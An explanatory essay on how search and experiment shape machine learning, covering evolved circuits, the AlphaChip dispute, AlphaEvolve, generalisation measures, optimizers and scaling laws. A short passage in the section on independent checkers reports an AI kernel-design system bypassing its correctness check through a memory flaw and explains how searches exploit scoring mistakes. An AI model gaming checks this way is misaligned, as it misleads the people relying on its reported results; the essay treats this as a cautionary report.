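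After several thousand rounds, Thompson had a circuit that worked well without the clock an engineer would normally use to keep time. The circuit did worse when he disabled a few cells that no wiring connected to the output. Those cells probably affected the rest of the circuit through some physical property of the chip, such as its power supply. The circuit also did worse on a different part of the same chip or at a different temperature, and it did not transfer reliably to other chips.

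Thompson measured performance on one chip under one set of conditions, so the search found a circuit that performed well in that setting. Ordinary designers rule out effects specific to one chip or setting by treating every signal as a 0 or a 1 and using a clock to decide when to read it. This gives up some of what the physics could offer, but the resulting circuits work on every chip, and people can understand them and prove things about them.

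Few people adopted Thompson's method for large designs. Tempesti (2007), in *Biological Inspiration in the Design of Computing Systems*, wrote that evolved hardware had hit a "scalability wall" and had not got beyond toy applications. He also thought unpredictability held back large learning networks.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

Google later applied search to the practical problem of placing a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as banks of memory. Its method, now called AlphaChip, trains a neural network to place the macros on a grid one at a time. Calculating a layout's final quality takes too long to do at every trial, so the network learns from a "proxy cost" that combines estimated wire length with measures of crowding. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the method with layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks.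 In 2021, Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that their layouts matched or beat those of human experts and took less than six hours to produce.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the Nature paper's method and found that it did not beat older ones. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, the paper's lead authors, answered that the team had skipped pre-training, in which the network is first trained on other designs. According to The Register (2023), they said that a learning method will of course do worse without prior experience. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean also objected that the critics had used too little computing power and outdated chip technology, and had not always trained the network to completion.

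In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised), the San Diego team tried to meet these objections. They used the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, allowed twice the suggested amount of training, and added designs in more modern technology. One of their cases was a processor called BlackParrot. The timing shortfall in the table is the total time by which signals arrive too late. The team counted one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

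| Method | Proxy cost | Length of finished wiring | Timing shortfall | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 metres | 1,487 nanoseconds | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 metres | 3,013 nanoseconds | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 metres | 868 nanoseconds | 0.31 |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 metres | 356 nanoseconds | 2.64 |
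| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 metres | 322 nanoseconds | does not apply |

Lower is better in every column. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. AlphaChip had the longest wires here, and the methods ranked in the same order by wire length when the team repeated the comparison in two other manufacturing technologies. However, across nine combinations of design and technology, AlphaChip had better timing than simulated annealing in six, though its wires were longer in seven.

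The table also shows that the score, proxy cost, was a poor guide to timing. The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best timing in the finished chip, while simulated annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of another design by proxy cost and by final quality. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and below 0.1 for timing. They included only layouts with a fairly low proxy cost, which probably makes the relation look weaker than it is over the full range. But a search mostly chooses among good layouts, so the score matters most among those layouts.

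Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is its own use of it. *That Chip Has Sailed* reports that the company used AlphaChip in three further generations of its AI chips, for a growing share of each chip and with a growing advantage over human experts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* attributes this improvement to training on blocks from earlier generations. The San Diego team did not have Google's private designs, so it could not test how much this training helps on them.

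Google's results do not show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial programs, and outsiders cannot check them. Patrick Madden, a chip design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public tests itself and astonish everyone. By 2026, Google had not published results from those tests.

The critics have faced questions too. Igor Markov, who wrote a well-known critique, works for Synopsys. The Data Center Dynamics article *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* describes Synopsys as a competitor. The journal that printed the critique later attached a notice that it was investigating whether Markov had disclosed enough. Nature investigated the original paper and left it standing with an addendum, but Kahng had already retracted the favourable commentary he wrote for the same issue.

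On the public evidence, the critics have the better case on whether AlphaChip's method is generally superior. AlphaChip may still be useful to Google, which can train it on its own chip designs. Testing methods on a shared set of designs could settle much of the dispute. Donoho credits this kind of challenge with machine learning's rapid progress.

### Language models that propose programs

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which searches for programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. A language model proposes changes, the computer scores the results, and the best candidates go into the next round of prompts. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, explain that AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of good programs so that the search does not settle on a single idea too early.

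Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced one result that can be checked by algebra and another that had to be measured. The first is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Anyone can confirm by algebra that the new method gives the right answer for every pair of tables. The second is a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google said recovered on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google had to measure this figure because it depends on the jobs the company runs. AlphaEvolve also found faster kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, and proposed a simplification to a circuit in one of Google's own chips.

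Cheng, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, used a free program based on AlphaEvolve to design algorithms for computer systems. One task was to spread a language model's "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the input, over many processors so that no processor is overloaded. The program found an algorithm that does this five times faster than the best one the researchers knew of. In most of their case studies, the program's algorithms matched or beat the best human designs within hours, at a cost of at most a few tens of dollars per study.

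The Berkeley researchers argue that computer systems suit this kind of search because solutions are easy to check. A program can confirm that a load balancer has assigned every task, and a simulator can measure its speed. The first check is much more reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to build a simulator that is faithful to the real system and uses few resources. *SIRIS* adds that the simulator's results also guide which designs the language model explores next, so an error in them can misdirect the whole search.

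In AlphaEvolve, the language model only proposes candidates, within a search procedure that people designed. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the search itself, though a separate program still scores the results. *AIChilles* (2026) describes a tool that looks for hidden weaknesses in evolved programs, including programs that score well on the workloads used to select them.

### Search with an independent checker

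A search is more likely than a person to find a flaw in its own scoring. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is useless but gets an excellent score because of a mistake in the scoring program. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one such candidate turns up among N is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

This probability is about 1% for ten candidates and about 63% for 1,000, and for 10,000 the event is almost certain. The search will then probably select the useless candidate, because it keeps whatever scores best. A faster search can increase this risk by testing more candidates.

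In February 2025, outsiders noticed that one of the speed-ups reported by Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had announced a system for designing kernels, was false. The company found that the system had bypassed the check for correct answers by exploiting a flaw in how the test used memory.

A separate check can catch such a candidate before anyone uses it, provided that the check rests on its own statement of what people want and the search cannot interfere with it. The Core i7 team's experience shows why the statement must be independent, since the proof compared the design with an outdated specification that contained the same mistake. The check should also cover cases outside the search. If Thompson had scored every circuit on several chips at several temperatures, the search would have rejected those that depended on one chip.

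Proof is the strongest check, because it covers every input in the specification. *AutoICE* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for C code that a computer can formally verify. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) mentions Robusta, a similar project that combines evolutionary search with mathematical reasoning to find networking rules with better worst-case guarantees. In these cases, people can accept a program that nobody fully understands if they trust the specification and the checker.

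Training a neural network is also a search, with the loss as its score. But people usually train a network because they cannot write down exactly what they want. For example, the sorted messages used to train an e-mail filter show what people want but do not define the right answer for a new message.

Researchers instead test the network on examples that they keep out of training. This is a kind of independent check, and it can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training data. But like Thompson's single chip, it covers only conditions similar to those the examples came from. Researchers can also prove narrow properties of some networks, such as that a tiny change to a photograph will not change its label, but such a proof does not show that the label was right.

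## Whether theory has helped people build learned systems

People who put experiment first and people who expect a general theory disagree about how much theory has contributed. Nearly every successful method in machine learning has some theory about it, so a theorem in the paper that introduced a method is weak evidence that theory helped people build it. Theory deserves credit for a method if the theory came before the method, people used it to predict something they could check, and practitioners adopted the method because of that prediction.

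Practitioners rarely write down why they adopted a method, so their reasons are hard to find out. If they keep using it after the theory behind it turns out to be wrong, they were probably relying on its results.

### Networks that fit random labels

The classical theory of generalisation came first, since some of it dates from 1971. It concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training examples and on new ones. Roughly, a model that can fit only a limited range of patterns should have a small gap.

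Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, reported the experiment with random labels described earlier. Besides ImageNet, they used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the correct labels and once with random ones, without retuning the settings.

| Network | Parameters | Correct labels: training / new images | Random labels: training / new images |
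|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. Many classical limits on this gap depend on the network and the images but not on the labels, so the same limit applies in both cases and must be at least 90 points. For the network trained with correct labels, such a limit guarantees a test accuracy of only about 10%, the same as guessing.

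Another classical explanation was regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising. Inception classified 89.05% of new images correctly with two of these techniques, a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% without them. They helped, but were not the main reason it generalised. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, that is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than in any network in the table.

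According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained on random labels do more than memorise. They also pick up properties of the images, which can either help or hurt when they later train on a real task. But the main puzzle remains. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, describes it as how a learning method can generalise well without a simple class of models to choose from. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training procedure favours certain solutions. They showed this for linear models, but said that it did not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

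The classical theory therefore gave practitioners little help in choosing a large network. They built networks with far more parameters than training examples and tested them to find out how well they generalised.

### Forty ways to predict the gap

Theorists had proposed other measures, including some that depend on a network's trained weights. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. The team, at Google, chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 until they all reached about the same loss. Repeats and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

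The team then checked whether networks with a higher value of each measure had a larger gap. The score is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order. But a measure can score well for a poor reason. Ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362. So Jiang and colleagues also calculated an average score for comparisons in which only one hyperparameter changed.

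| Measure | All pairs | One hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| VC dimension, a classical measure of what a network can fit | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Depth alone, with guesses for ties | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Path norm, based on the weights along each route through the network | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best of the main sharpness measures | 0.484 | 0.516 |

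A score of −0.537 means that the spectral bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, so choosing the network with the worse value would have been right more often than choosing the one with the better value. The theorem behind the bound is still true, because a bound can hold for every network and still rank them badly if it is far above the actual gaps.

The sharpness measures did best, and the best of them ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. These measures depend on how far one can disturb the weights before the network starts making mistakes on its training data. Researchers had arrived at sharpness partly by experiment, though some versions of it also have theory behind them.

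Even this success was less general than the averages suggest. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) retested 24 measures and found that each predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one group of comparisons. Some were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons on house numbers, but none was reliable across both datasets. *Position* (2025) still describes many such measures as fragile. Developers have also had little reason to wait for a better measure, because they can estimate the gap directly by testing a network on examples they kept out of training.

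### Batch normalization

In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which made networks train faster and more reliably. For each internal unit, the computer takes the unit's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then rescales and shifts the results by learned amounts.

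When training changes an early layer, the inputs to the next layer change too, so the next layer has to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and expected batch normalization to work because it would reduce the shift by holding the average and spread of each layer's inputs steady. Most people accepted this explanation, and by 2018 the method was standard. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) mentions an early objection by Lipton and Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown that reducing the shift accounted for the method's success.

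Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by putting the shift back. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization step. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the layers' inputs were less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one without noise and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all, which shows that the noise was strong enough to matter.

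The researchers also tried a broader definition of shift, measuring how much the slope of the loss for one layer changed when training updated the layers before it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had at least as much shift as those without it. In a 25-layer linear network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization and a great deal with it, yet the version with batch normalization trained much better.

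Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The slope at one point is then a better guide to the slope a little farther on, so training can safely take larger steps. They measured this effect and proved that it should occur under certain conditions. Other normalization methods had similar benefits, even when they made the layers' inputs less stable. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) agrees that one can explain the method without internal covariate shift, and adds that internal covariate shift is too vague an idea to refute easily.

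Here the theory led people to the method, but it was probably wrong. The better explanation came three years later, when the method was already in general use. A mistaken idea can be valuable if it suggests an experiment that nobody would otherwise have run. Rahimi's alchemists similarly discovered metallurgy while holding false theories of matter.

### The proof that came with Adam

The update rule Adam came with a mathematical proof. At each step, it changes a parameter by

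−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is an average of recent slopes, and v is an average of recent squared slopes. Dividing by √v gives parameters with steep and shallow slopes steps of similar size. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who published Adam in 2015, included a proof that its average loss would approach that of the best fixed choice of parameters, for a class of simple problems.

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found a mistake in the proof that Adam converges. Kingma and Ba had in effect assumed that the factor multiplying m, the running average of gradients, never grows from one step to the next, but it can grow when v, the running average of squared gradients, shrinks.

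The counterexample has one parameter, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The slopes add up to +1 over three steps, so the best value of the parameter is −1, and ordinary gradient descent moves towards it. Suppose that m is just the latest slope and that v keeps a tenth of its old value at each step. Only the slope of 3 moves the parameter towards −1, but once v has settled into its cycle, Adam divides that slope by a number nearly as large, so the parameter moves only about 1.05η. The two slopes of −1 move it about 0.76η and 0.97η towards +1. The net movement is therefore 0.68η towards +1 every three steps, and the parameter ends up at +1, the worst value.

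An earlier version of the paper won one of three best-paper awards at a leading conference in 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Reddi and colleagues offered a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found an error in the proof for AMSGrad and gave a new proof.

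Practitioners mostly kept using Adam. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (July 2026), Heilman and Mohanty still called it the most popular method of its kind and noted that the 2015 Adam paper had nearly 250,000 citations. They extended the 2018 negative result to every constant setting of Adam's two averages, using slopes no larger than 3. The 2018 result already covered the settings used to train BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

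These results do not mean that people were foolish to keep Adam. In the counterexamples, a mathematician chooses the slopes after seeing Adam's settings. Heilman and Mohanty describe other research in which the settings are chosen after the problem is fixed, and Adam can then converge. This is closer to practice, since developers tune Adam on the data they have.

Based on their example, Reddi and colleagues advised giving v a long memory of past slopes. BERT's developers used a setting of 0.999, which gives v a memory of roughly 1,000 steps. The later three models were trained with a setting of 0.95, or about 20 steps, contrary to that advice, and they were still very capable. Neither the original proof nor its correction, then, seems to have determined how people use Adam.

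### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

The case that theory helped is much stronger for hyperparameter transfer. Developers had long guessed the settings for large networks from those that worked in small ones, with unreliable results. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived a rule for transferring these settings from the "rich" infinite-width limit described earlier, in which training still changes the features however wide the network is.

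The best learning rate depends on width because weight changes of the same size have a larger effect in a wider network. A hidden unit that receives n numbers, each about 1 in size, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way to reduce the loss, so the changes mostly reinforce each other and their effect on the sum grows as n.

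Adam divides by √v, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. One step can therefore change the unit's sum by about n × η.

| Width n | Hidden-layer learning rate η | Approximate change in the sum, n × η |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| 8,192 | 0.003 | 24.6 |
| 8,192 | 0.00009375 | 0.77 |

The wider network has 32 times as many inputs to each unit, so the same learning rate has 32 times the effect and training may become unstable. Dividing the learning rate of 0.003 by 32, to about 0.00009, restores the original effect.

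If a developer made the learning rate of the whole network 32 times lower, the layer that turns each word into a list of numbers would hardly learn, because it does not add up more terms as the network gets wider. Under the rule of Yang and colleagues, this layer keeps its learning rate with the Adam optimizer, while the rates of the hidden and output layers fall in proportion to width. The rule also changes the size of the starting weights in the output layer and one scaling factor inside transformers.

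In a simple image network that Yang and colleagues trained with ordinary gradient descent, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. When they used the gradient-descent version of the rule, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192. On a translation task, the computation needed for five trials at full size was enough for 64 trials on a network a quarter as wide. Copying the settings without the rule made training break down.

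The savings in compute were larger for language models. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the resulting model did better than the published one. They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run, and the resulting model did better overall than the published one of the same size.

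As a control for the comparison with GPT-3, Yang and colleagues trained a second model with the original settings, but by mistake they gave it a different method of representing word positions from the model with the new settings. They also trained the model with the new settings at higher numerical precision, to stop it from breaking down. Some of the improvement may have come from these differences, and on one test the new model did worse than both the control and the published version. These problems affect the claim of better performance, but not the estimate of how much computation the tuning took.

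As *Quick Paper Review* suggests, people could certainly have found part of this by experiment, such as that wide networks need lower learning rates. But the complete rule covers the starting weights and learning rates of three kinds of layer, and treats each kind differently. If each of these six quantities could scale with width in just three ways, there would be 729 combinations to test, each at several widths. Developers had also not found a reliable rule by trial and error, despite having years to do so.

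The rule came from earlier mathematics, and its main prediction, that the best learning rate would stay the same, held up in experiments. There is less evidence about how widely developers use it, because many keep their training settings private. Simon and colleagues call this line of work highly successful. A team that copies settings to a model it can afford to train only once is certainly relying on the rule, but it may trust the rule because of other people's experiments rather than the derivation.

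### Depth and the unexplained part of the success

The 2022 rule had a theoretical basis only for width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings often carried over to deeper networks, but only in one of the two common arrangements of the transformer. The best size for the starting weights did not carry over well. Settings that control regularisation did not carry over reliably at all, since they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network.

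Theorists later extended the mathematics to depth. In most deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, which could grow out of control as people add layers. To prevent this, people can divide each layer's output by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. These two scalings give the infinite-depth limits mentioned earlier. Simon and colleagues consider it an open problem to extend the rules to other kinds of size, such as the number and size of a model's experts.

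The argument for width also has a gap. The mathematics describes the limit of infinite width, but people use the rule on networks a few hundred or a few thousand units wide. Transfer is useful only if the small network is wide enough that its best learning rate has nearly stopped changing with width, but narrow enough that a larger network would still perform better. In the experiments, the best learning rate settled at much smaller widths than the loss did. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it for others to explain.

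Simon and colleagues describe later work that suggests an answer. A few overall properties of the network seem to settle quickly as width increases, and these roughly determine the best settings. If so, the rule's practical success depends on a fact about real networks that the original proof did not include. Theorists found the right rule without knowing that it would work so well at ordinary widths.

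### Muon and other new optimizers

Simon and colleagues also give theory some credit for several recent optimizers, which are update rules such as Adam. One is Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, whereas Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one table. It splits the proposed change to that table into patterns of different strengths, much as Saxe and colleagues split up their data, and then makes the strengths nearly equal. Patterns with strengths of 4, 1 and 0.1 would all end up at about 1, so weak patterns in the slopes have more influence on the weights.

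In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. By 2026, Muon was a serious alternative to Adam, though Adam remained more common. The difference is hard to estimate because the developers of many leading models do not disclose their optimizers.

It is also hard to judge how much credit theory deserves. A theoretical argument can suggest an optimizer without predicting how much faster it will train a real model. Developers have good reason to run their own tests, since retests have often found smaller speed-ups than inventors claimed. Simon and colleagues themselves write that it is still unclear why Adam and Muon consistently beat simpler methods on language models. Heilman and Mohanty's negative result also covers Muon, so Muon users have no general guarantee of convergence either.

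### What would settle the question

For optimizers, correctly predicting a failure would be convincing evidence. Theorists would name a kind of network or dataset on which Muon should do worse than Adam, say by how much, and publish the prediction before anyone ran the comparison. A measure of generalisation could be tested in a similar way, on datasets its inventors had never seen.

The most direct evidence would come from a contest between two teams to train a new architecture that nobody had trained at full size. One team would derive its settings from theory and publish them in advance. The other would train small versions, plot the best settings against size, and extend the curve. Both would then train the full-sized network, with the same total computing budget. Theory would have helped if the derived settings led to a lower loss, or to the same loss after fewer trial runs. If the second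 team did equally well, extrapolating from small experiments would have been enough. The teams would have to repeat the contest with several architectures, since either could win once by luck.

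## Whether small experiments can stand in for theory: scaling laws and data selection

The second team in that contest would train small networks and extrapolate from the results to larger ones. Developers of language models already do this to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. If cheap runs reliably predict expensive ones, researchers can choose among designs without deriving the best one from theory, even when a full-sized trial costs millions.

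### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted one scaling law to the final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L is the loss, an average that is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next token can't always be known. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on limited text. Researchers find the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the extra losses shrink as N and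 D grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The table uses these values for a small model and two large DeepMind models, with rounded results.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
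| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

A loss of 2.530 is equivalent to guessing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.974 to guessing among about 7.2. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so Chinchilla needed 4,900 times as much computation as the small model would.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated from their smaller runs that a model trained with about as much computation as Gopher should be about a quarter of its size and train on about four times as much text. They then trained Chinchilla that way, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This is a strong case for experiment, because they made a costly decision correctly by extending measured curves well beyond the largest model they had measured.

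### Why two groups gave different advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan and others had also fitted scaling laws, and they advised using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both model size and text about 3.2 times. With 100 times the computation, Kaplan's rule gives a model 30 times larger, while Hoffmann's gives one 10 times larger. Developers followed Kaplan's rule for a while. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter.

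Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rate schedule was the reason. People usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and others had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs stopped before the learning rate had fallen and looked worse than they should have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result and then changed one part of the method at a time, analysing more than 900 training runs in all. The best model size grows as the computing budget raised to the exponent shown in the table.

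| Method, on one set of web text | Exponent | Growth in best model size for 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and others | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Also count the work done by the network's last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also lower the learning rate by the end of each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the batch size and update rule for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

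Kaplan and others had made a rough correction for batch size, which is why their published advice was 5.5 times rather than nearly seven.

Most of the difference came from how researchers trained small models and counted their computation. The last layer accounts for a large share of the computation in a small network, so leaving it out understated the total by up to 90%. The warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, was so long that some small models were still in it when they should have finished training. The batches were also too large for small models. The factor that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the explanation had little effect.

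Careful controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for were enough to find these errors without a theory. But the errors were hard to see, because small runs can follow a law almost perfectly even when part of the law comes from how researchers ran them. The usual measure of such a fit is R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the flawed method, R² was 0.999, slightly higher than the 0.997 they got after correcting it.

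Hoffmann's fit also had a fault. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Hoffmann's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and that the smaller value made it stop too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper further worsened the predictions. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

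The two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss for small models. For the 1-billion-parameter model above, the original unrounded constants give a loss of 2.531 and the corrected ones 2.530. For Chinchilla they give 1.921 and 1.974, which is about twice the difference the formula predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher.

The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details others would need to check them. Researchers also choose the shape of the formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the usual one. The two formulas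 predicted distant runs about equally well when fitted to one full collection of runs, but when fitted to a more limited selection from it, the new formula had about a sixth of the usual formula's error.

### How small a model can be

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models below about 100 million parameters can reveal a reliable scaling law, although many researchers had concluded that such models are too small. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million, and varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. No law was visible with four combinations. The law appeared with 64 but was imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

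Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a small model will probably miss the best ones, and the resulting noise hides the scaling law. Thorough tuning is practical at this size, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

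They tried their method on the old question of whether a transformer's normalization layers should come before or after its main sub-layers. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before", finally persuaded by a theoretical analysis. The new experiments gave the same answer with about 1,500 runs, which together used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The result also depended on assuming that both designs had the same E. When they fitted E separately for each design, "after" appeared to win at sizes they had not tested.

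This weakness affects any comparison of scaling laws. As N and D grow, the other two terms shrink and the forecast depends increasingly on E, which small runs measure badly. The same team fitted the law to several independent samples of small runs and got widely varying values for E, although the curves agreed closely near the data. Researchers therefore still have to use judgement, even with hundreds of runs. The team advises them to look at several signs, such as whether a design gets easier to tune as it grows, and to trust the law mostly near the sizes they have measured.

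### Deriving an exponent

Researchers still have to measure these exponents, because nobody can reliably predict them for realistic systems. Some theorists trace them to the structure of the data, while others think the architecture and update rule may matter too. Simon and colleagues mention one recent step towards deriving them.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) takes that step, but only for b, the exponent for the amount of text. It starts from how far back a model can usefully look. Suppose the connection between tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as 1/nᵝ. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false connections with a strength of about 1/√D. A model can learn only from connections stronger than this noise, so the farthest useful distance grows as D to the power 1/(2β).

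Looking farther back also makes the next token easier to predict. If the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as 1/nᵞ, the two steps together give

b = γ / (2β)

If β were 1, a value invented for this example, 16 times as much training text would let a model use text from four times as far back. The researchers measured γ as 0.325 in TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories. With that γ, the fourfold increase would reduce the part of the loss that more text can remove by about 36%.

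They measured both numbers for TinyStories and for a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained several kinds of transformer on different amounts of each. The slopes of the loss curves closely matched the formula, which has no constants to adjust. This partly answers the earlier question of what theorists should measure in ordinary text. But the formula applies only when the amount of text is the limiting factor, so it does not give a, the exponent for model size. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, which the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks. They had to train networks to measure γ, because nobody can count enough examples of every long sequence of words. The value was nearly the same for three kinds of transformer, so it seems to be a property of the text.

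### From loss to performance on tasks

Developers want a model that can write programs or answer questions, and they use the loss as a stand-in for these abilities. *Position*, a paper by Stella Biderman and colleagues calling for more research on training, describes predicting the loss as routine and predicting capabilities as the remaining challenge.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. As models grow, some abilities improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse.

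One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, but a task may depend on only a small fraction of them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict a language model's later scores from its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44% better than those from S-shaped curves. If this result holds up, developers could make useful forecasts without even an empirical law that a person could write down.

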